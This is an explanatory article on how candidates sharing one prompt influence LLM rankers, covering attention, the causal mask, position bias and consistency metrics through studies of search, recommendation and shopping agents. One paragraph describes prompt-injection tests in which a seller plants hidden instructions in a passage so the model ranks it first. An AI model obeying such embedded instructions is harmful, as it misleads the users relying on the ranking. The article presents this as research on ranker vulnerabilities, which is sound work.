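# How candidates in a shared prompt influence one another when a language model ranks them

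## What does it mean to rank candidates in one shared prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a given piece of writing. Developers also use these models to rank items, called candidates, such as web pages by how well they answer a question, products by how well they suit a buyer, or student answers by quality. Candidates are in a shared prompt when a single input contains several of them. The model's judgement of one candidate can then depend on the wording of the others, their place in the list, and sometimes their presence alone.

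Much of the research comes from search. *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline with two main stages. First, a fast retriever scans the whole collection and returns a shortlist, usually of 100 documents in experiments. A common choice is BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. A slower, more thorough model, the reranker, then reorders only that shortlist. Recommendation systems work the same way but use the user's history in place of the query, as Bito, Ren and He (2026) explain in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*. The same kind of prompt can serve hiring tools that compare résumés, shopping agents that choose between listings, and automatic graders such as the one that Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested on short science answers in *Rubric-Conditioned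 LLM Grading*.

### Four ways to put the question

Suppose a shopper asks for wireless headphones for long flights, and the retriever returns three listings. A costs $80 and its battery lasts 30 hours. B costs $100 and its battery lasts 40 hours. A and B are near-equal because neither is clearly better. C costs $90 and its battery lasts 20 hours. From here on, A and B are the pair whose comparison matters, and C is the third candidate, which may be absent, present, moved or rewritten.

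In **pointwise** judging the model sees one listing at a time. The prompt contains the request and listing A, and asks whether A suits the shopper, yes or no. The program does not need the written answer. It reads the scores S that the model assigns to the two possible answers and turns them into a single number:

relevance of A = exp(S_yes) / (exp(S_yes) + exp(S_no))

If three separate calls score A at 0.82, B at 0.80 and C at 0.55, the ranking is A, B, C, and no candidate has shared a prompt with another.

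In **pairwise** judging, the prompt contains two listings and the model picks the better one. Three listings make three pairs, which take three calls, or six if each pair runs in both orders, and the program counts the wins. In **setwise** judging, which Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, the prompt contains a small set and the model picks only the best. For example, it picks A from A, B and C, then picks B from the remaining two in a second call. If the program can read the probability of each label, it can sort by those probabilities and skip the second call. In **listwise** judging, the prompt also contains all three listings, but the model writes out the whole order, A > B > C.

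Zhuang and colleagues give the number of calls needed to compare every pair in both orders as N² − N, which is only 6 for three listings but 9,900 for 100. Sorting methods avoid most of these comparisons. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such method, heapsort, took 123 calls on average to find the top ten of 100 candidates, using setwise judging on sets of three.

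| Format | Candidates per prompt | What the model returns | Calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | a score | 100 |
| Pairwise | 2 | the better one | 9,900 for all pairs in both orders |
| Setwise | a few | the best one | about 123 for a top ten (sets of three, heapsort) |
| Listwise | often 20 | an ordered list | 9 for one pass of a sliding window |

Pointwise judging takes less compute than most pairwise schemes, but *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) argues for comparison because of calibration. Pointwise scores come from separate prompts, so sorting by them requires a 0.82 in one prompt to mean the same as a 0.82 in another. That is hard to achieve, and ranking needs only relative order.

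Papers do not always use the names of these formats in the same way. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) uses "setwise" for prompts that ask for all the relevant documents in a set, not just the best one. In *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models*, Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) packed 20 passages into one request and then asked a separate question about each. They call this "pointwise", which is accurate for the questions, but the passages still share a prompt, so the label does not guarantee that a candidate was alone.

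### When the list is longer than the prompt

In 2023, ChatGPT could not process a hundred passages at once. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) therefore introduced a sliding window that moves up the retriever's list from the bottom. With a window of 20 candidates and a step of 10, the model first orders the candidates at places 81 to 100. The window then moves up to places 71 to 90, so the model ranks the top ten from the first window alongside ten new candidates. The ninth and last window covers places 1 to 20. These settings are the default in *RankLLM* (2025), a software package for reranking, and Ebrahimi and colleagues still used them in 2026 for one of their listwise baselines.

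One sliding-window pass does not sort the whole list. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Windows Are Not the End*, compare it to a single pass of bubble sort, which guarantees only that the top item ends up in place. A sliding-window pass with a step of 10 guarantees only the top ten, and only if the model's preferences stay the same from one window to the next.

The window also determines which candidates can influence each other directly. Suppose A starts at position 12 and C at position 95. C reaches a prompt that contains A only if it finishes in the top half of seven windows in a row. If it drops out earlier, it can affect A only indirectly, by helping or blocking the progress of other candidates. Such long climbs happen, but *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) reports that many relevant passages stayed "trapped" near their starting point and moved up only within their own window or the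 next.

Newer models accept much longer inputs, so windows are no longer strictly necessary. Liu and colleagues gave several models all 100 passages in one call. Without extra training, the results were mostly worse than with windows, slightly worse for GPT-4o and much worse for a small Mistral model. After training on the task, the single call gave better results than windows. Li and colleagues also show the model the entire pool, but ask only for the best and worst candidates. The program removes both and asks again, so it orders 100 candidates in 50 calls. With both methods, C shares a prompt with A from the start, wherever the retriever placed C.

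### What C can do to A and B

Attention connects the candidates in a shared prompt by letting the model use other pieces of text when it processes one piece. This connection can have several different effects, and an experiment on one of them does not show whether the others occur.

An **order effect** occurs when changing only the order of the listings, for example from A, B, C to C, B, A, changes the model's verdict. Bito and colleagues treat this as a fault because candidates form an unordered set, so their order in the prompt should carry no meaning. There is a small exception in practice, because an early position is weak evidence of relevance when the program keeps the retriever's order, though not when it shuffles the list.

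A **set effect** is a change in how A and B compare that is caused by which other candidates are present. One can test for this by keeping A and B in first and second place and adding C at the end. (Putting C first would push A and B down, and an order effect could then be mistaken for a set effect.) A model without set effects satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the list. In the example, C may well cause a set effect. It is more expensive than A and has a shorter battery life, but it is cheaper than B. An added candidate like this, worse than one rival in every respect but not worse than the other in every respect, is called a decoy.

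When a model grades a batch, it writes one score after another, and the scores already written become part of the text from which it produces the next. A **carry-over effect** is a shift in an item's score caused by the items or scores that came before it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, placed the same moderately relevant passages after either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. The models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly gave the moderate passages lower scores after the highly relevant ones. Because the two batches contained different passages, the set changed as well. A carry-over effect can change items' scores without changing their order. For example, an excellent C at the start of a batch could lower the scores of A and B equally.

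C's seller can also add a sentence to the listing that is addressed to the model rather than the shopper. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of **hidden instruction** in search passages. One tells the model to name the passage as the most relevant, and the other redefines relevance so that the passage fits. With such an instruction in its listing, C is a crafted candidate, while A and B, whose text has not changed, are untouched candidates. In their test of model preferences, Yin and colleagues counted an attack as a success when the altered passage came first. We can learn little about A and B from this measure, because a successful C pushes both down one place and may leave their order unchanged. Finding out whether C's text can also change the order of A and B requires a separate test.

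### Comparison that the user wants

When candidates share a prompt, each one's rank is meant to depend somewhat on the others. If C offered the same headphones as A from another seller, a shopper would gain little from seeing both near the top, so a good ranking would move C down. Zhu and colleagues consider diverse results one of the proper goals of a reranker. Pointwise scoring can't provide this diversity because it would give A and C almost the same score and place them side by side. *RLPO* (2026), a paper on ranking long lists of reviews, makes this point about redundancy among the top results.

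The duplicate is a reason to move C, but not to prefer A to B. If A and B were tied before C was added and A leads afterwards, the user has received a different answer about A and B without any new information on how they compare.

The two cases are not always easy to tell apart. C's listing might mention that the maker of B has recalled its product, and a careful human buyer would use that information too. Similarly, a teacher who grades on a curve wants each mark to depend on the rest of the class, unlike one who marks against a rubric. Whether a shift in how A ranks against B is unwanted therefore depends on what the user asked for. The shift is easiest to interpret when C contains no information about A or B.

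### Three measures on a short list

**nDCG@10** measures the quality of the top ten results against grades that human assessors have given. Let the grades be 3 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The measure divides each grade by log₂(place + 1), adds up the results for the first ten places, and divides the total by the highest total that any order could reach. For the ranking C, A, B:

- total: 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 3/2 = 4.39
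- best possible total, from A, B, C: 3/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 5.39
- nDCG@10 = 4.39 / 5.39 = 0.81

This version uses the grade as the gain, as Ebrahimi and colleagues do; other versions give high grades extra weight. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C both score a perfect 1 because A and B have the same grade. A reranker could therefore reverse A and B every time the candidates are shuffled without changing its score.

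**Kendall's tau** compares two rankings and needs no grades. It is the number of pairs they order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C agree on two pairs (A over C, B over C) and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, which reflects the swap that nDCG@10 missed. Bito and colleagues measure consistency as the average tau between rankings of shuffled inputs. Measuring a set effect requires first removing C from the longer ranking, and with only A and B left, tau can only be 1 or −1.

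**Log-odds** can detect smaller shifts, provided the model supplies probabilities. Suppose that without C, the model gives A and B a probability of 0.50 each, so the log-odds are ln(0.50/0.50) = 0. With C in the list, the probabilities become 0.48 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.20 for C. The log-odds are now ln(0.48/0.32) = 0.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a shift of 0.41 towards A. If the probabilities had instead become 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, A and B would both have lost probability to C, but the log-odds would still be 0 and there would be no set effect.

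Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) based *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* on this measure, though their options were category labels for bank queries, other user requests and news items, not documents to rank. They averaged each figure over both orders of A and B to control for order effects. The model often returned slightly different probabilities for the same prompt, so they also repeated identical calls to measure this noise. Without knowing its size, one can't tell whether a shift of 0.41 nats is meaningful.

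## How can the text of one candidate affect the judgement of another?

If the log-odds between A and B change when C joins the list, information from C's text must have reached the point where the model picks a label. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which only one component, attention, passes information between different parts of a text (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*). Attention can carry C's influence while the model processes the prompt, and also while it writes its answer, because the model attends to what it has already written.

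### Attention and the causal mask

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, and then a small network processes each vector separately.

To do this, the layer computes three more vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes. (Despite the name, a query vector is not the search query, which is called the request from here on.) For token i and token j:

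- score: s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d, where d is the length of the vectors
- weight: w_ij = exp(s_ij) / (the sum of exp(s_im) over all tokens m that i can use)

The second step, the softmax, makes each token's weights add up to 1. The layer then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the token's existing vector. It runs many copies of this process in parallel, called attention heads, each with different learned settings.

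Most chat models are decoder-only, so a single stack of layers both processes the prompt and writes the answer. These models have a causal mask, which lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. If a prompt lists candidates A, B and C in that order, A's tokens can't use the text of B or C, B's tokens can use A's text but not C's, and C's tokens can use the text of both A and B. The tokens after the listings, including the question and the last token before the answer, can use all three.

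### What changes when C joins the list

Suppose each listing is one token, and a closing token gives A a score of 1.2, B 1.0 and C 0.8. The exponentials of these scores are 3.32, 2.72 and 2.23.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 0.55 | 0.45 | – | 1.22 |
| With C | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.22 |

C reduces the attention on both A and B, but the ratio between their attention weights stays at exp(1.2 − 1.0) = 1.22 because their shared denominator cancels out. With fixed queries and keys, a single attention head therefore satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. So does the final step of the model, where another softmax turns each label's score into a probability. The log-odds between the labels A and B are the difference between their scores, whatever score C has.

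The ratio changes only if the queries or keys change, which can easily happen after the first layer. By then the closing token has mixed some of C's value into its own vector, and the next layer computes its query from that vector. In an example with two-number vectors and no division by √d, A's key is (1, 0), for a low price, and B's key is (0, 1), for a long battery life. The query (1.2, 1.0) gives the scores above. If C's text moves the query to (1.3, 0.9), the ratio rises to exp(0.4) = 1.49, although neither listing has changed. C can also change the keys if it comes early enough for A's and B's tokens to attend to it. The log-odds can change even if the ratio doesn't, because the closing token now receives a mixture that contains some of C, and later layers may respond to that mixture in a way that favours A or B.

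*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this competition for attention at a large scale. The researchers trained a small model to pick the relevant document from a list, and restricted attention so that each document's tokens could use only that document. As the list grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the relevant document's share of the attention output in one later layer fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total size of that output fell by only about 36%, so material from other documents had largely replaced the relevant document's contribution. When the researchers let only the 256 highest-scoring documents through to the later layers, the share of web search questions on which the model's first choice was correct rose from 0.2% to 18.8%, which supports the explanation that competition for attention was causing errors.

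The relevant document's score before the softmax also fell, which competition can't explain. The document's keys could not depend on the other documents, so the queries of the closing tokens must have changed. This is an inference from the design, and Gollapudi and colleagues did not test it separately. Their lists were also far longer than the 20 to 100 candidates usual in reranking.

### C listed first and C listed last

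The causal mask leads to different predictions for different places in the list.

| Order | Tokens that can use C's text | What C can change |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | closing tokens | how the closing tokens weigh A and B |
| A, C, B | B and closing tokens | the above, plus B's vectors and position |
| C, A, B | A, B and closing tokens | the above, plus A's vectors and position |

When C comes last, the vectors of A and B are the same in every layer as without C, so a set effect can arise only in the closing tokens or in the answer. When C comes first, it can also change how the model represents A and B, and it moves both to later positions in the prompt. Set effects are likely to be larger in this case, but the influences could also cancel out. The table is derived from how the mask works and does not report measurements.

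The prediction for C in last place holds only if the text before A is identical in both prompts, and often it isn't. The standard listwise prompt from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, reprinted in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su, 2024), starts by stating how many passages follow. Going from two listings to three would change that number, which can affect how the model processes A's tokens.

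Gupta, You and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to pick relevant documents and found, in *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models*, that each document's tokens attended mainly to their own document and to the opening instruction. They then trained a version with no attention between documents, and both versions named a correct document first for 28.7% of requests. The closing tokens could apparently compare the documents without the documents attending to each other. But this accuracy figure depends only on the top choice, so a third document could have reversed the order of two lower-placed ones in the unrestricted model without affecting it.

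### The answer as a second route

A listwise reranker writes its ranking one identifier at a time. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, write the training objective in terms of the probability of each identifier given the prompt and all the identifiers before it. For three listings:

P(C > A > B) = P(C) × P(A, given "C >") × P(B, given "C > A >")

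Suppose the probabilities for first place are 0.48 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.20 for C, and C happens to come first. If the model only removed C and rescaled the other probabilities, those for second place would be 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. But the text "C >" is now part of the input, and the next choice comes from a new token with its own queries, so the probabilities could instead be 0.45 and 0.55. Carry-over effects in batch grading can arise in the same way. The formula shows that this influence is possible, but not how large it is.

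C's place in the prompt doesn't matter for this route, because the answer comes after all the listings. The route disappears if the program uses only the first step and sorts the candidates by the scores the model gives their identifiers for first place. Qiao and colleagues did this in their own models, so any order effect in those models arose before they had written anything.

Some order effects come from the surrounding program. Models sometimes leave identifiers out, and Qiao and colleagues note that programs commonly append the missing passages in their original order, which favours those the retriever placed early. Faulty output is common with weak models. Chen and colleagues found that only 34.3% of Mistral 7B's listwise rankings had the right format, against 99.2% for Llama-3.1 8B.

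### What attention reveals about relevance

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, used activation patching to trace how information about relevance moves through Llama-3.1-8B. The method takes three runs. In the first, the prompt contains a relevant document and the model answers "yes". In the second, an irrelevant document replaces it and the model answers "no". The third repeats the second, but with one component's output copied from the first run. If the answer moves back towards "yes", that component carries information about relevance.

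The effect was strongest at the document's tokens in early layers, at the instruction's tokens in middle layers, and at the last token from about layer 15 onwards. The pattern was similar for pairs of documents, where the two runs differed only in which document came first. Replacing the outputs of 80 important attention heads, out of 1,024, with their average values reduced the pairwise judgements to chance level, while doing the same to 80 random heads made almost no difference. These results are causal evidence that information from the candidates collects in the closing tokens, where C could affect the comparison of A and B. But the tests covered only single documents and pairs, and did not include a third candidate.

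Attention-based rerankers provide evidence from longer lists. Chen and colleagues put all the documents before the request, add up the attention from the request's tokens to each document, and rank by the total without generating any text. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *HeadRank*, the causal mask requires this order because the request's tokens can use the documents only if the documents come first. In this order, the documents' tokens contain no information about the request, so the matching has to happen in the request's tokens.

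Raw attention turned out to be a biased measure. Chen and colleagues replaced the request with "N/A", which should make all documents equally relevant, and found that the first and last documents still received more attention than those in the middle, as did titles, names and punctuation. They therefore subtract this built-in share:

calibrated score = attention with the real request − attention with "N/A"

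If A receives 0.030 and B receives 0.034 with the real request, B leads. With "N/A" as the request, A receives 0.010 and B receives 0.020 because it stands at the end. Subtracting the "N/A" scores gives calibrated scores of 0.020 for A and 0.014 for B, so A leads. Leaving out the calibration lowered the average nDCG@10 on two test collections from 57.1 to 50.0, on a scale up to 100.

Calibration doesn't make the candidates independent, however. C is present in both runs, so the subtraction doesn't remove C's effect on A and B for that particular request. The order of the candidates also still has some effect. On a collection of questions about COVID-19, the calibrated method with Llama-3.1 8B scored 66.8 when the documents were in the retriever's order and 72.8 when Chen and colleagues reversed them.

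Later work found further limits to attention as a sign of relevance. Wang and colleagues report that documents in the middle of longer lists receive almost identical scores. In *ReAttn*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) observe that a few tokens in a few documents attract most of the attention, and that documents which merely share words with the request score too highly. Their remedy gives less weight to request words that occur in many candidates, which makes a document's score depend on the other candidates in the list. For example, if the request contains the word "flights" and only A's listing has it, the word's weight is 0.37 when A and B are the only candidates. Adding C lowers the weight to 0.21 if C's listing also has the word and raises it to 0.50 if it doesn't. In both cases A's score changes and B's stays the same.

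### Why early candidates tend to do better

Qiao and colleagues found that the listwise rerankers they examined were less likely to move a passage to the top if it appeared late in the prompt. They propose two causes. One is the models' architecture, in which attention weakens with distance and the first tokens of a text attract extra attention regardless of their meaning. The other is training data in which relevant passages mostly come early, because a retriever has already sorted them.

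Qiao and colleagues cite earlier work for the architectural cause and do not test it themselves. Neither part of this cause explains the pattern well by itself. If attention weakens with distance, that would favour the last candidates, because the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt. Extra attention to the first tokens need not help the first candidate, because those tokens usually belong to the instruction.

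A better explanation, from Wu and colleagues, is that the causal mask favours early text more strongly with every layer. Suppose there are four tokens, A, B, C and a closing token, and each divides its attention equally among all the tokens up to and including itself. After one layer, the closing token has drawn 25% from each. In the second layer, B, C and the closing token already contain some of A, so the shares become 52% for A, 27% for B, 15% for C and 6% for the closing token itself. Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find the matching item among eight, with the correct item equally likely to be in any position. The networks still favoured early items, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Architecture alone can therefore produce the preference, at least in toy networks.

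The calculation leaves out the residual connection, which adds the result of attention to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that this connection shifts influence back towards recent tokens, as do position signals that favour nearby text. The combined result is often a U shape, in which the beginning and end have more influence than the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average discrepancy between predicted and measured influence at each position was 0.09 for this theory and 0.62 for the earlier one without residual connections. The study measured the influence of tokens on a model's output and did not examine rankings of candidates.

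Qiao and colleagues tested the second cause by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on three versions of the data. They compared the average nDCG@10 on ten test collections, first with the passages in the retriever's order and then in shuffled order.

| Training data | Retriever's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Random shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Each passage rotated through different parts of the list | 51.9 | 51.9 |

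All three cases used the same architecture, so the training data must explain why one lost 9.9 points and another lost none. Part of the 9.9-point loss may reflect sensible use of the retriever's order, which shuffling destroys. The result in the last row is still consistent with an architectural cause, because balanced data could have taught the model to compensate for it.

### Models without a causal mask on the prompt

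Encoder-decoder models process the prompt with one stack of layers, the encoder, and write the answer with another, the decoder. The encoder normally has no causal mask, so if all the listings go through it together, A's tokens can use C's text wherever C stands. Even in last place, C can then change the vectors of A and B, which the mask in a decoder-only model would prevent. The difference that the mask creates between first and last place should therefore disappear, but set effects remain possible.

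Order effects remain possible without a causal mask. Wu and colleagues compared two-layer toy networks with and without the mask, after training them on data in which the correct item always came first or last. Without position signals, only the network with the mask favoured the first place. With position signals, both learned to favour the first and last places. Removing the mask therefore eliminates one cause of order effects but not the influence of skewed training data. The decoder of an encoder-decoder model also writes its ranking one identifier at a time, so earlier parts of the answer can affect later ones, as in a decoder-only model.

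## How much does the order of the candidates change the ranking?

In 2023, shuffling the candidates could make a listwise reranker worse than no reranker at all. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 43 web search questions with 100 passages each, using the sliding window. The ranking from BM25, a keyword formula, had an nDCG@10 of 50.6 (all nDCG@10 figures in this section are out of 100). The model's reranking scored 65.8 when it started from BM25's order, 32.8 when it started from that order reversed, and 25.2 when it started from a random order.

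Much of this collapse probably came from the sliding window. The same paper includes a test with 21 other questions and only 20 shuffled passages for each, which fit into one prompt. On that test, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 75.7 and GPT-4 scored 90.5, against 55.8 for BM25. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the model could clearly rank a short shuffled list well. In a shuffled list of 100, many relevant passages start near the bottom and can get stuck there. A preference for early passages can't fully explain the collapse, because it would make the reversed order the worst of the three, and the random order was worse.

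### Search results in a different order

Qiao and colleagues took the top 20 passages that the retriever Contriever found for questions from MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches, and moved the relevant passage to each position from 1 to 20. Three existing rerankers, RankZephyr, First and ListT5, all did worse when the relevant passage came late. The passages were the same each time, so only their order can explain the difference. A model that Qiao and colleagues trained to reduce this effect performed almost equally well at all 20 positions, but RankZephyr did better than it when the relevant passage was in the first three. Some of RankZephyr's success on ordinary lists may therefore come from a bias toward passages near the top.

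Shuffling the whole list lowered RankZephyr's average score across ten test collections from 51.1 to 49.8, First's from 51.6 to 49.8, and ListT5's from 49.1 to 48.8. All three still scored higher than Contriever's own ranking, which scored 43.1. The changes were larger on some collections. First lost 3.2 points on a set of financial questions, while ListT5 gained 4.8 points on a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

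These small losses depend on the models' training. RankZephyr's training data included shuffled lists. But Qiao and colleagues trained a model only on lists in the retriever's order, and it fell below Contriever alone, so the 2023 result was not unique to ChatGPT.

Reversing the list is a harsher test than shuffling it. *ResRank* (2026) presents a reranker that compresses each passage before ranking the list, and reports that reversing BM25's order lowered its score by more than 6 points on average. Random order scored between the original and reversed orders, which is consistent with a preference for early passages. The paper argues that this weakness matters little in practice because retrievers already put relevant passages first. That is reasonable for ordinary search, but Qiao and colleagues mention lists that aren't ordered by relevance, such as news feeds sorted by date and results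 merged from several search engines.

More recent models differ widely in how much they depend on the order. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (November 2026) gave models 100 passages as options in a single request. On SciFact, where the task is to find evidence for or against scientific claims, random order lowered Perplexity v1.2's score by 13.0 points, to below BM25, and its successor v1.3's by 4.9 points (95% interval 2.8 to 7.0). Drex Max v1.1 also depended heavily on the order, while Gemini Decision 1 did not depend on it. GPT-6 Luna scored higher with shuffled passages on BRIGHT, a set of search tasks that require reasoning, partly because it refused fewer queries in that run.

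| Model | Test | Retriever alone | Reranked from retriever's order | Reranked from random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 43 web questions | 50.6 | 65.8 | 25.2 |
| Model trained only on ordered lists | ten collections | 43.1 | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| First | ten collections | 43.1 | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| RankZephyr | ten collections | 43.1 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Perplexity v1.2 | SciFact | 67.9 | 78.7 | 65.7 |
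| Perplexity v1.3 | SciFact | 67.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 |

A fall in nDCG@10 can overstate an order effect, partly because a model may make sensible use of the retriever's order. Ties can also contribute. *Decision Models as Rerankers* notes that passages with tied scores keep the order in which they arrived, so a model that gives many ties will do better with the retriever's order even if it has no preference for any position. nDCG@10 can also hide an order effect, because it doesn't change when equally relevant passages swap places.

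### How often two shuffles disagree

Bito and colleagues compared the rankings themselves in a study of recommendation. They tested three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on two datasets, MovieLens-32M (films) and Amazon Books. A conventional recommender supplied lists of 15, 25 or 50 candidates, and each model ranked each list 20 times, with the candidates in a random order each time. The researchers derived the rankings from the probabilities that the model gave to the candidates' labels, so the same prompt always produced the same ranking. Any difference between two rankings of a list therefore came from the order of the candidates.

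They defined three measures of consistency, which the three headphone listings can illustrate. Suppose a model is given A, B and C in all six possible orders. It always ranks C last, and it ranks whichever of A and B comes first in the prompt at the top. Three of the orders then produce the ranking A, B, C, and the other three produce B, A, C.

**Pairwise preference instability** measures how much the preference between two candidates depends on their positions. Let q be the share of rankings that place A above B. For each combination of positions, one calculates q separately and then subtracts the lowest value from the highest:

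instability of A and B = highest q − lowest q

In the example, q is 1 when A comes before B and 0 when B comes before A, so the instability of this pair is 1. The other two pairs (A and C, B and C) never change, so their instability is 0. The average over the three pairs is 0.33.

**Global preference inconsistency** measures how badly a single ranking fits all the results. One looks for the ranking that contradicts as few of the observed preferences as possible, and reports the share that it still contradicts. Here A, B, C is a best fit. It contradicts half of the results for A and B and none of the others, so the inconsistency is 0.5 / 3 = 0.17. (With 25 candidates there are too many possible rankings to try them all, so Bito and colleagues used an approximate search.)

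**Listwise output consistency** is the average Kendall's tau over all pairs of rankings. The six rankings form 15 pairs. In six pairs the rankings are identical, with a tau of 1, and in the other nine they differ by one swap, with a tau of 0.33. The average is (6 × 1 + 9 × 0.33) / 15 = 0.60.

For lists of 25 candidates, without any attempt to reduce the order effect, the results were:

| Model | Films: pairwise instability | Films: global inconsistency | Films: average tau | Books: pairwise instability | Books: global inconsistency | Books: average tau |
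|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

The tau values are the easiest to interpret, because (1 − tau) / 2 is the share of pairs that two rankings order differently. A list of 25 candidates has 300 pairs. At a tau of 0.58, the rankings from two shuffles of the same list differ on 21% of pairs, or about 63. At 0.70, they differ on 15%, or about 45. These differences are large, given that shuffling adds no information about the films or books.

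The pairwise instability of 0.48 is useful for comparing models, but it probably overstates how much a candidate's own position matters. Twenty shuffles rarely put the same two candidates in exactly the same positions twice, so Bito and colleagues grouped the positions into broad regions, such as the start, middle and end of the list. Three regions give nine combinations for each pair of candidates, so 20 rankings leave only about two per combination. If the model is undecided about a pair, and its choice changes with the order of the other candidates, the highest and lowest q will often be 1 and 0 by chance. Bito and colleagues also acknowledge that the agreement between the three measures is not independent confirmation, because all three come from the same rankings.

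### Why equal exposure is not enough

A common check for order effects is to look at each input position separately. Bito and colleagues define a position's exposure as the probability that a candidate placed there finishes in the top k. If the experimenter shuffles the lists and the model ignores order, then with 25 candidates and a top five, every position should have an exposure of 5/25, or 20%.

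A model can pass this check and still be unstable, because exposure is averaged over many candidates and requests, and opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose a model compares listings A and B for two shoppers, in both orders. It always picks the listing shown first for one shopper and the listing shown last for the other. Each position then wins exactly half of the time, as it would with an unbiased model, but swapping the listings reverses the choice for both shoppers.

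Even exposure across positions does not guarantee stable rankings. One of the corrective methods that Bito and colleagues tested made exposure more even, but the average tau between its rankings fell below 0.13. It also placed a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method did, so measuring accuracy and exposure would not have revealed the instability. However, if a model's rankings never change when the list is shuffled, exposure must be equal across positions.

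### Early, middle or late

The search rerankers that Qiao and colleagues tested favoured early candidates, but many other models do not. When Bito and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B to recommend films, it was less likely to put a candidate in its top five if the candidate came early in the prompt. This held for lists of 15, 25 and 50 candidates.

*Ranked by Position* (2026) found a third pattern, also with films from MovieLens. The experiment moved one film through every input position while keeping the other candidates the same, and recorded where the model ranked that film. Films that were not relevant to the user ranked highest when placed a little after the start of the list, and lower when placed first or towards the end. The average rank differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst positions. In the same test, the average rank from a second reranker, designed to ignore position,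 varied by only 0.06 places, so the measurement method can't have produced the pattern.

When there are only two candidates, the second often has the advantage. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) had language models choose between two solutions to the same problem in mathematics, general knowledge or chess. The judge saw each pair in both orders, so differences in quality should cancel out. GPT-5-mini picked the first solution in only 32% to 36% of comparisons when GPT-5.2 had written both. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the first in 43% to 49%.

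Even on one set of problems, the same judge can favor the first solution or the second depending on which model wrote them. On competition mathematics, GPT-5-mini picked the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written the solutions, and 68% of the time when the much smaller Qwen3-8B had written them. Guan and Du don't explain the difference, but it means that a correction measured on one set of candidates, such as a fixed bonus for the second position, could increase the bias on another.

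The format of the answer can also affect the apparent direction of order bias. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked two large open models to rank five texts, shown in random order, by qualities such as humour. If order had no effect, the first text shown would rank lowest 20% of the time. In a test on humour alone, it ranked lowest 39% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 67% with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across all settings, the share ranged from 4% to 73%. The models' answers began with the lowest-ranked text, so the apparent bias against early texts may reflect a tendency to begin with the text they had seen first. In a ranking that starts with the best, the same tendency would favour early candidates.

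### Shopping agents

In shopping, order effects can be worth money to sellers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES and asked AI agents to buy one of eight products arranged in two rows of four. They tested eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 versions of the page for each. In every version they randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored", so a product's position was unrelated to its quality.

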